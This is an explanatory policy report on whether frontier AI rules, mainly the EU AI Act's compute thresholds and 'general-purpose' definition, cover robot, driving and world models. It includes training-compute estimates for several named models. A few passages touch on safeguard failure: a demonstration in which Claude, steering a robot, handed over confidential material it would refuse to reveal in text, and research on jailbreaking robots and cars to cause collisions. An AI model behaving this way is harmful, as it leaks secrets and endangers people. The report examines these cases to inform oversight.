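# Robots, self-driving cars and the definition of frontier AI

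## What frontier oversight is, and how a robot or car could fall outside it

Frontier oversight is the set of duties that laws and company commitments attach to the most capable AI models, whatever product a model ends up in. The duties include assessing a model's risks, testing what it can do, protecting it from theft, reporting serious incidents and giving governments access. They developed around the models behind chatbots. In the past four years or so, companies have also begun to build large models that drive cars and move robots. Whether frontier oversight applies to these models depends on how each law or commitment defines the AI it covers.

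For example, in March 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) presented VLA 2.0, a driving system with one large network at its core that turns camera images directly into driving decisions. The company said it was applying the same "underlying architecture" to robotaxis, humanoid robots and flying vehicles. An architecture is a network's design, so these products may share a design without running the same trained network. In June XPENG (2026) said the model had billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each training round used more than four trillion tokens, the small units into which developers cut video, text or movements. Xianming Liu, who runs the driving work, told Electrek that AI training costs roughly 300 million yuan, or $41 million, a month (*Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD*, 2026).

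A company that trains models on this scale has to find out whether the rules for the most capable AI apply to it. The answer could well be different for the car and the humanoid robot.

### What the duties are for

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control are the three dangers that did most to shape frontier oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on each, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The worry about weapons is that a model could give a novice the details of a pathogen and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out in their own tests. Models can also find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and criminals and state-associated groups already use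 them in their cyber operations. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet do this, though they were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously.

All three dangers come from what a model knows or can work out, so they are present in any product that uses the model. This is why the duties fall on the model's developer and begin before release. Tests for dangerous capabilities are supposed to show whether the model could help build a weapon or break into a network. Security measures protect the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who obtains them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Incident reports provide evidence of what went wrong in use. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks,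 which typically contain "if-then" commitments to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues found that these practices were still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of them into law.

Bengio and colleagues give a section each to eight risks, and none of them is injury by a machine, such as a robot or car hitting someone. The omission is understandable, since regulators were dealing with dangerous vehicles and factory machines long before anyone trained a large model.

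### The terms that decide coverage

A *model* is the trained network, and a *system* is the product around it. Bengio and colleagues use the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. In a car, the driving network is the model, and the system also includes the cameras, chips and safety features. Liu told Electrek that the radar in recent XPENG cars is not connected to the main driving network and instead serves a separate emergency braking and steering system, so that one can fail without the other. A rule about models would cover the driving network but not the brakes. An inspector applying a rule about vehicles would assess the whole car and might never test the network on its own.

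Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where classical robots and software agents overlap. A factory welding arm has a body but little autonomy, while a chatbot has autonomy but no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing, meant to distinguish recent products from older robotics. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, prefer "physical AI" and define it by direct physical action, which includes a drone or a self-driving car but excludes a chatbot that persuades a person to do something.

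Many of the newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and instructions and puts out movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the type back to a model called RT-2 and explain that developers start with a vision-language model already trained on text and pictures from the web, then train it further on robot data. In one popular method, described in the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, developers reassign the least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary to represent movements. People then operate a robot by remote control while the developers record the camera images, the instruction and the motions, and the model learns to produce the tokens that reproduce those motions. Other designs attach a separate module for the movements.

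Kadam and Parsa find that most recent models of this type have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. Some work on several kinds of machine, such as NavFoM, a navigation model that covers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. XPENG's driving model accepts spoken or written instructions but produces no language while driving. Liu explains that the cameras deliver about two billion visual tokens a second and the steering wheel and pedals need perhaps ten or twenty, so an intermediate step in words would only add delay. A definition based on producing text would fit such a model badly, even if it was developed from the same earlier models as a chatbot and cost as much.

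A *world model* predicts how a scene will unfold, often as video. The term is used loosely, but *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves it for models that predict how a robot's actions change what happens next, which excludes video generators whose output merely looks plausible. XPENG's X-World generates video of what would happen if the car moved in a given way. The company uses it to test driving software, to train that software by trial and error and to produce artificial training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes driving world models that learned only from safe, expert driving and then failed on hazardous behaviour, a weakness that a project called ReSim tries to correct. A world model used in these ways doesn't control a machine itself, but developers have begun to combine world models with models that do. XPENG now trains its driving network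 to predict the next camera images and the car's next action together.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and usually written as a power of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. (The same letters sometimes refer to operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.) Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures capability only indirectly, and it is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from letting them compute for longer when they are used.

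*Driving automation levels* run from 0 to 5 on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must supervise throughout. From Level 3, the system drives while engaged, and at Level 4, within set areas or conditions, it needs no human to take over. The levels describe how a person and a driving system divide the work, not how capable the network is. XPENG designed VLA 2.0 for Level 4, with one software architecture for Levels 2 and 4, but describes the system as supervised. Two cars with very similar software can therefore be at different levels, a difference that matters a great deal in vehicle law but may not matter in a law about AI models.

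### Five ways a model can stand to a rule

A typical frontier rule describes a kind of AI, often sets a threshold within that kind, sometimes lists exceptions, and then assigns duties to someone. A robot or driving model can fall outside the rule at any of these points, and it matters which. The examples that follow are invented.

*The model does not meet the definition.* Suppose a port operator trains an enormous network to steer its cranes, and the network can only lift and place containers. A rule for models that can do a wide variety of tasks would not apply to it, even if the operator used a hundred times as much data. Real cases will be harder to settle, because someone has to decide what counts as a task. Bengio and colleagues contrast general-purpose AI with "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, and they class robot models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA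 as general-purpose. A robot company's lawyer might reply that folding towels and stacking plates are the same task, moving objects. The classification by Bengio and colleagues is scientific and has no legal force, so whether a model is covered depends on each law's wording, including the EU's test of "significant generality".

*It meets the definition but falls below a threshold.* A start-up sells a household robot that cooks, cleans and answers questions. Everyone agrees that its model is general-purpose, but the duties begin at a certain amount of training compute, and the start-up used a twentieth of that. The next version may cross that threshold and come under the duties even if the robot's purpose stays the same, whereas the crane network would have to become a different sort of model.

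*The rule expressly exempts it.* A law on large models might exempt AI in farm machinery. A tractor maker's model could then meet the law's definition and exceed its threshold, and the maker would still have no obligations under that law. The legislature may have thought that farm machinery inspectors already covered this AI, or tractor makers may have lobbied for the exemption, but it applies whatever the reason.

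*The rule covers the robot or car only through its base model.* A large laboratory releases a vision-language model and carries out all the tests the rule requires. A warehouse company then trains that model on recordings of robot arms and sells the result. The warehouse company has no duties under the rule, although it taught the model to move things.

The usefulness of the laboratory's tests here depends on what survives the retraining, and the evidence on that is limited. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit set up to promote this kind of research, found in its own experiments that concepts from the original model do survive, but it says their interaction with the new movement vocabulary is poorly understood. It also describes a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material on request and handed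 it to the user, although Claude refuses to give out a user's secrets in text. This was only one demonstration, but it suggests that a change of setting alone can make a safeguard fail, because Claude was operating the robot as a language model and had not been converted into a vision-language-action model.

*Different rules cover it.* A robotaxi company's network can only drive, and no frontier definition fits it. But a transport authority must approve the vehicle type before the company may sell any cars, the company must report crashes, and the authority can order a recall. These are product safety rules, which apply to a class of product whatever technology it contains. They can apply alongside any of the other relations. The tractor maker's model, for example, may be exempt from the law on large models but subject to machinery law, in which case an accurate verdict has to mention both.

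### When being outside is a gap

Only some of these situations are gaps, in which a model poses a danger that no rule requires anyone to look for. The crane network contains no information about pathogens, so nothing is lost by leaving it out of weapons testing, and port safety law can deal with falling containers. The household robot below the threshold is harder to judge, because leaving it out is a gap only if small models have the dangerous abilities. Whether the tractor is a gap depends on what machinery inspectors actually check. The warehouse robot is the most likely gap of the invented cases, because the laboratory tested the model before it could move anything and nobody has to test the version that can.

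Whether other rules cover a robot or car also has to be checked separately for each danger. Alt and colleagues note that existing robot standards aim to prevent collisions above a critical force. That aim does not cover a robot handing a knife to a toddler. They regard self-driving cars as the branch of physical AI with the best-established safety practice, because road safety centres on not hitting things, while a kitchen robot has to touch things all day. Deliberate misuse raises a similar difficulty, since a crash test would not reveal whether a robot or car is vulnerable to it. Researchers cited by Perlo and colleagues have shown that robots and driving assistants containing language models can be open to jailbreaking, the use of crafted instructions to get round a model's safeguards, and that an attacker might use this to cause a collision on purpose.

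Perlo and colleagues conclude that current policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient. They judge those policies against a long list of risks, from physical injury to job losses, inequality and unhealthy attachment to robots. Neither vehicle approval nor a test for bioweapons knowledge is designed to address unemployment. Their finding is therefore not by itself evidence of a gap in frontier oversight, though the part about jailbreaking comes close.

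XPENG's plans show how widely oversight could differ within one company. Its cars go on the road, where vehicle authorities have long experience. Its humanoid robot is due to start work as a guide in the company's shops in early 2027. A humanoid is not a vehicle, so any product rules for it must come from outside vehicle regulation. XPENG's world model, X-World, is used in testing and training. It is not in any product a customer can buy, so product safety rules may not apply to it.

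## Training compute: how robot and driving models measure up

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models the heaviest duties apply to. The usual thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the United States, and few robot or driving models come near either through their own training. But most of them are built on a model already trained on text and pictures, so their totals depend heavily on whether that earlier training counts. One of the five test models below exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if it does.

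### The five test models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is an example of a frontier laboratory adapting its own main models for robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the current generation of three models in July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model that controls two-armed robots and whole humanoids, including their legs and fingers. Gemini Robotics ER 2 does the planning. It takes in text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text, which it uses to talk to people and instruct the action model. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The third is a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. It builds on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and outputs only numbers for the robot's movements, according to Google DeepMind's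 *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

An action model can also produce text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how the previous generation's action model generated short notes for itself before moving, such as an instruction to move the gripper to the left. The July announcement and the model cards don't give a size or compute figure for any of the three new models.

OpenVLA is an example of a robot model built on a small open base model. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs seven numbers that control a robot arm. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the developers combined Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, with two networks that process images, then trained the result on 970,000 recordings of robots at work. Physical Intelligence's π series is of the same type. OpenVLA is old by the standards of the field, but its developers published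 training details that companies tend not to release, and its size is still within the range that Kadam and Parsa found for most such models.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is an example of a driving network with no language output. Version 15 began to reach customers on 21 November 2026. Its release notes, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, describe an "end-to-end driving network", which normally means that one trained network handles everything from camera images to steering and braking. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the part that interprets the images learned from millions of internet videos, and that Tesla also uses it in its robotaxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus.

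The description "no language output" may still fit Tesla's system. Nedelea's account mentions no such output, but it doesn't rule out some use of language inside the network. The car now generates video. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, reports that a model with 1 billion parameters draws the street scene on the driver's screen. Even if Tesla's system doesn't fit the description, XPENG's VLA 2.0 does, since it produces no language while driving.

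NVIDIA's Alpamayo is an example of a driving model that reasons in language. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced it, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. The model receives images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It first writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, and a second component then produces the path for the car to follow. That component can use everything the language part has processed, including the images, so in principle it could drive well while ignoring the written explanation. The newest version that *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) cites is Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters.

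Cosmos, also from NVIDIA, is the example of world models here. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the first version, which worked mainly with video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a much broader family of models that take in and generate language, images, video, audio and movements. The larger released version, Super, has 64 billion parameters and the smaller, Nano, has 16 billion. Both start from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download the two Cosmos models. Cosmos 3 can do the usual job of a world model, answer written questions about a picture and, with further training, control a robot arm. It is therefore harder to classify under a definition of frontier AI than a model that only predicts video.

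### How to estimate training compute

There are two common methods, and a careful estimate uses both where the figures allow. The first works from the model and its data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. If developers go through the same data several times, each pass adds to the training compute.

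The second method works from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Estimates often use a figure of 40 per cent. NVIDIA measured 30 per cent for Cosmos 3 Super and 23 per cent for Nano, so the usual figure may be too high for models that handle video.

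NVIDIA's H100, for years the standard chip for this work, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers normally use for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about 7 hours, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in 290 days. A start-up could rent enough chips to reach 10^23 FLOP, but 10^26 requires a much larger cluster or many months of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

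### OpenVLA and the π series

For OpenVLA the hardware method is the easier one. Its developers used 64 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 14 days, or 21,500 chip-hours. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation:

21,500 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 10^22 FLOP

The cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish this in about 40 minutes.

Training the base model took much more compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so the version with 7 billion parameters took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The robot training added about 12 per cent to that, well below the one-third threshold at which EU guidance gives a company that modifies a model its own duties. Together the two stages took roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^25. The image networks add some compute, but not enough to change this comparison.

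Commercial robot models of the same period used no more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that π0 and π0.5 each took 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and that Helix, from the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, took 8.8 × 10^22.

These totals will probably rise even if robot models stay small, because newer base models have had far more training for their size. The robot model in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), for example, uses a Qwen3-VL base with 4 billion parameters. Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, this would take around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times what the larger OpenVLA inherited.

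### Cosmos

*Cosmos 3* gives enough detail for both methods. Super has two halves of 32 billion parameters each, one for understanding and one for generating, and each token passes through only one of them, so the right figure for the formula is 32 billion. NVIDIA trained the generating half on 17.86 trillion tokens of images, video and audio, then on 1.9 trillion more in a stage that added movements. The first method gives:

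6 × (32 × 10^9) × (19.76 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

NVIDIA also measured training speed. Each chip processed about 7.6 million tokens an hour and performed 673 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 19.76 trillion tokens take 2.6 million chip-hours, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of chips, which the paper gives as 2,048 in one place and 4,096 in another. This estimate is higher than the one from the six-operations formula, probably because that formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in its sequence. That computation is minor for short texts but heavy for video sequences of up to 74,000 tokens.

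Both results are below 10^25 FLOP, but they exclude the training of Qwen3-VL. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter language model on the full 36 trillion tokens, that stage took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total for Super to 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^25. Super would then exceed the EU's threshold only if the base model's training counts as well as NVIDIA's own. The estimate is too rough to settle a legal case this close to the threshold, but it does show that a world model for robots and cars can already use about as much training compute as the models the EU had in mind.

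NVIDIA reportedly used 10,000 H100s for three months on the first Cosmos family, which at 40 per cent utilisation is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is an upper limit for the family as a whole, since the chips can't have been busy all the time. Several models shared the cluster, so each may have used far less.

### Tesla, Alpamayo and Gemini Robotics

Tesla doesn't publish the training compute of its driving networks, and even their size is uncertain. A Chinese social-media post, *特斯拉在美推出FSDv15 参数增至100亿* (人间百味集, 2026), gives 10 billion parameters for FSD version 15, up from 1 billion. The post is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible for a car's onboard computer and good enough for a rough bound. Training a network of that size on about four trillion tokens, roughly what XPENG reported for a training round, would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take around 170 trillion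 tokens, about forty times as many.

Token counts for driving deserve some suspicion. Liu said XPENG's cameras produce two billion tokens a second, and at that rate four trillion tokens would cover only 33 minutes of footage. The company must be counting its training tokens after heavy compression, and Tesla and other companies may not count theirs the same way.

XPENG's training budget of $41 million a month would buy about 3 × 10^25 FLOP every month if the company paid $2 an hour for a chip like the H100. That price is an assumption, as XPENG's real costs are not public. Most of the compute presumably goes on experiments, simulation and models that never reach a car, but a carmaker with this budget could train a model above 10^25 FLOP if it saw a reason to. It might also train a large model in the data centre and use it to teach the small one in the car, in which case the car's network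 would be a poor guide to the compute used to produce it.

Alpamayo has 10 billion parameters. If it had been trained on as many tokens as Alibaba reported for Qwen3, its training would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, including the training of its base model. NVIDIA would have needed nearly five times as much data to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the model is very likely below that level.

Gemini Robotics took at least as much training compute as the Gemini model it is built on, but Google hasn't published that model's figure. The main Gemini models of 2026 likely used at least 10^25 FLOP, given Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models at ten times that level. The planning model is somewhat less certain to reach 10^25 because it is based on Flash, a lighter version of Gemini. The Gemma-based model that runs on the robot is probably far below that level. A network with 4 billion parameters, for example,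 would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach it.

| Test model | Output | Parameters | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Movements; text from the planning model | Unpublished | Unpublished; with its Gemini base, plausibly above 10^25 |
| OpenVLA | Movements | 7 billion | 10^22; 9 × 10^22 with its base |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | Driving; video on the driver's screen | Perhaps 10 billion | Unpublished; about 2 × 10^23 on XPENG's token count |
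| Alpamayo 1.5 | Written reasoning and a path | 10 billion | Probably below 2 × 10^24 with its base |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Text, images, video, audio and movements | 64 billion | 4 to 6 × 10^24; 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^25 with its base |

### Why compute is a poor guide to what a robot can do

Lawmakers chose compute because language models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Robots fit that pattern less well, partly because there is so little robot data to train on. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on movement using 61,300 hours of recordings. Two thirds of those show human hands filmed from a head-mounted camera, and only 5,400 hours show robots. At the highest resolution in the training data, an hour of video becomes about 19 million tokens, so one pass of Super's generating half through all the robot recordings takes around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. NVIDIA would have to repeat them about 500 times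 to reach 10^25. OpenVLA's developers found repetition useful and went through their data 27 times, compared with the one or two passes that are normal for a language model, but that is still far short of 500.

Humanoids have the least data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* found that recordings from other kinds of robot helped most on the humanoid, because Google had so few recordings of humanoids. Techniques for transferring skills between machines may therefore matter more than a longer training run. Google's latest on-robot model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

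A robot or car also has to react in time, which limits the size of the network it can carry. OpenVLA produced about six actions a second on a high-end gaming card. NVIDIA needed two workstation cards to run a robot arm with Cosmos 3 Nano, and had to skip the step that turns the model's predictions into viewable video. A world model that makes training data in a data centre has no such deadline, so it can be as large as its developer can afford. The resulting ranking is odd for safety purposes, because Cosmos 3 Super used perhaps fifty times as much training compute as a network that steers a car at motorway speed. A robot model that learns from the world model's videos also benefits from that compute, but a count of the robot model's own training run would leave it out.

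Comparisons between models also suggest that the kind of data matters at least as much as the amount of compute. OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, a Google model with 55 billion parameters, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. Its developers credit more varied robot data and better image processing. *Cosmos 3* gives a clearer example, from tests in which models answer questions about driving scenes. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 40.7, below the 46.4 scored by the 8-billion-parameter version. After NVIDIA trained the larger version further on robotics, driving and similar material, it scored 79.3, against 47.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number and maximum length of the training examples imply that this extra training took at most about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2 per cent of the compute used to train the base model. NVIDIA chose the tests, and they measure how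 well models answer questions about driving, not how well they drive. Even so, a regulator tracking only total compute would have seen almost no change while the score nearly doubled.

Epoch AI notes that the largest models for handling objects with robot arms typically use about 1 per cent of the compute of frontier models in other fields, and infers that a lack of compute doesn't seem to be holding them back. (Helix used less than a thousandth of the compute of models above 10^26 FLOP.) The inference is reasonable, since companies that wanted more compute could buy it. But more compute could still help, even if something else is scarcer at present.

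There is some evidence that more compute improves robot models. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 Nano further on 350 hours of robot-arm recordings, and the resulting model reached first place on three public robot rankings. In the paper's main comparison it scored 39.7, against 28.1 for π0.5. Including the training of its base model, Nano used roughly fifty times as much compute as π0.5. The two models also differ in design and data, so compute can't explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that developers can overcome the shortage of robot data by training on ordinary video first. If others copy this approach, the training compute of robot models will move towards the legal thresholds over the next few years. Within the Cosmos family, the gains from size look modest. Super used about twice Nano's compute and scored 57.8 to Nano's 55.1 on questions about robotics, and 26.0 to 25.5 on predicting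 the results of a robot's movements.

Tesla's figures aren't enough to settle the question for driving. The company credits the new image-processing part of version 15 with a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a human has to step in. As Nedelea points out, it hasn't said how often these happened before or under what conditions. The reported tenfold growth in parameters may have contributed to the improvement, or most of it may have come from the internet videos.

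How much this weakness matters depends on the danger a rule is meant to address. Whether a household robot crushes a hand has little to do with how much text its base model was trained on. But knowledge of pathogens or software weaknesses comes mainly from that text, so a threshold that counts the base model's compute may still identify the models worth testing for such knowledge. Google's on-robot model complicates this slightly. According to its model card, the usual risks of generated content are small because the model can only output movements. That seems right for the product as sold, but someone who obtained the weights might be able to retrain the model to produce text again.

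## What "general-purpose" means in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for large models, and both apply only to models that are "general-purpose". At the lower level, the developer has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the upper level adds risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reporting and security for the weights. Frontier oversight in the EU starts at the upper level, so a robot or driving model that isn't general-purpose isn't subject to it, however much compute went into the model.

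### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as a type of "AI model", so the trained network inside a robot can meet the definition but the robot as a whole can't. The definition includes models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word of a text. The words "including where" before this phrase make self-supervision an example rather than a condition, so a driving network that learned by imitating human drivers could still qualify.

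The definition mainly requires that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't define generality, competence or a task, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the definition to robots.

The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market. It covers only models that other developers can build into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", a condition that a robot model able to run on several kinds of machine would satisfy. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

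That last exception is narrower than it looks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it supplies to others. If XPENG's world model, X-World, were general-purpose and the company sold cars in the EU whose software depended on it, the Act's duties for general-purpose models could apply even though customers cannot buy X-World.

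The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, partly clarify which models count as general. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should qualify. Read literally, this would cover many robot models, since most have 3 to 7 billion parameters and are built on base models trained this way. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks. It doesn't mention movement, but the outputs it lists are only examples.

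### The Commission's criterion

The European Commission enforces these duties, and in July 2025 it approved the content of guidelines on which models the duties cover. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under what the European Commission's guidelines call an indicative criterion, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission repeats both conditions on its AI Act help desk.

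The compute threshold is the amount developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). It raised the figure because several of the models used to set it were research projects by academics and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. Several robot models, including OpenVLA, π0.5 and Helix, fall between the two figures. OpenVLA took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, including its base model, but this estimate leaves out the training of its two image networks, which could put it over the final threshold. Robot models built on newer base models are probably already well above it.

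For these models, the output condition matters more. The European Commission explains that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." (A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text or video.) The Commission also includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce a very wide range of pictures, but it does not list models that output movement.

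This reasoning fits a network trained only on road data, but it fits a vision-language-action model less well, because that model has already learned from a large body of text and uses language to understand its instructions. Such a model may well store knowledge and reason with it, and lack only the ability to put the results into words.

The Commission also gives examples of models outside the definition, nearly all of them trained with 10^24 FLOP. Two are relevant here: a model that only plays chess or video games, and one that only models weather patterns or physical systems. Both lack the listed outputs, and the Commission regards both as narrow. Other examples produce a listed output but are still too narrow, such as a model that only transcribes speech or one that generates songs with lyrics.

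These last examples depend on a residual test that applies "exceptionally". Under this test, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it has both the generality and the range. A robot model without language output could qualify this way.

Earlier documents suggested that more models could qualify this way. In the consultation, the European Commission said that models unable to generate text or images could qualify if they were comparably general, without calling such cases exceptional. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, says that a model working in a single modality can be general if the modality is flexible enough, and that a model can remain general after its developer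 has tuned it for one task. Neither document has more legal force than the guidelines, but a lawyer arguing that robots are covered would cite both.

### Hundreds of chores, or one task?

A household robot might run on a model that follows spoken instructions, does several hundred chores and outputs only movements. Even if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, it would fail the output condition. Its status would then depend on the residual test, and so on whether the chores count as hundreds of tasks or as the single task of moving.

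The Commission's example of video games favours the narrow answer. Racing games and puzzle games need quite different skills, but the Commission describes playing them as a narrow set of tasks. By the same logic, washing dishes and making beds might count as a narrow set of tasks for a robot, because both are housework.

The Commission must be counting tasks by what a model gets done, because it clearly doesn't treat translating contracts and correcting software as one task just because both produce text. By that count, moving wouldn't be a single task either, since frying an egg and folding a shirt look about as distinct as translating and programming. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that chores share most of their skills, such as grasping and carrying, while a chatbot's work extends across law, medicine and code. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and the Act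 doesn't set a minimum number of tasks.

A better test may be whether the robot can do chores it has never practised. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), general-purpose systems rely on an internal representation that lets them do many tasks they weren't specifically trained to do. A robot that can load an unfamiliar dishwasher on request has a stronger claim to being general-purpose than one that has learned 300 chores one at a time and fails at the 301st. Google's on-robot model, which can adapt to a new robot but needs examples to do so, falls somewhere in between.

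Researchers advising the Commission have proposed a more formal test, and a silent robot would probably fail it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from 14 cognitive abilities and reduce them to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

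Burden and colleagues would score a model in each of four domains, which don't include movement, using existing benchmarks and comparisons with people. They would then combine the scores into one measure of generality. A household robot might do well at searching, but it would have no obvious way to give its answer to a logic problem. Its overall score would then depend heavily on how the scores are combined. With scores of 80, 60, 60 and 0, an ordinary average gives 50, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, gives zero. Burden and colleagues consider both methods and leave the choice and the pass mark open. Their study is advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

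The closest parallel is in biology, where ESM3, a family of models, designs proteins and predicts their structure and function without taking in or producing human language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act leaves open whether generality within one field is enough to count as general-purpose. They believe ESM3 could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier, and they think the Act should cover it. They conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully do so at present, in large part because of the guidelines' language condition and example about physical systems.

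One of their figures looks wrong. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, but the six-operations formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure better fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The small version, which anyone can download, may therefore also fail the compute condition. This doesn't affect the argument for the large version, and a robot model with no language output would be in much the same position.

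There is a good case that a robot that can handle unfamiliar chores is general-purpose under the wording of the Act alone. Under the guidelines, it is more likely to fall outside the definition, because the Commission reserves the residual test for exceptional cases and the closest examples it gives are all excluded. The Court could take a different view.

Many household robots will talk, which can bring the network that moves them within the Act's definition of "general-purpose". A network that produces both speech and movement meets the criterion if it was trained with enough compute. If the manufacturer puts speech in a separate model, as Google does with its planning model, the network that moves the arms does not meet it, even though the owner might notice no difference between the two robots.

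### Systemic risk

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, and may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

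The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if it used less compute. The criteria in Annex XIII include the results of capability tests, the number of users and the tools that the model can use. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission has said that a model's level of autonomy can be decisive. It describes agents as taking in information from their environment and acting on it, which also fits robots rather well.

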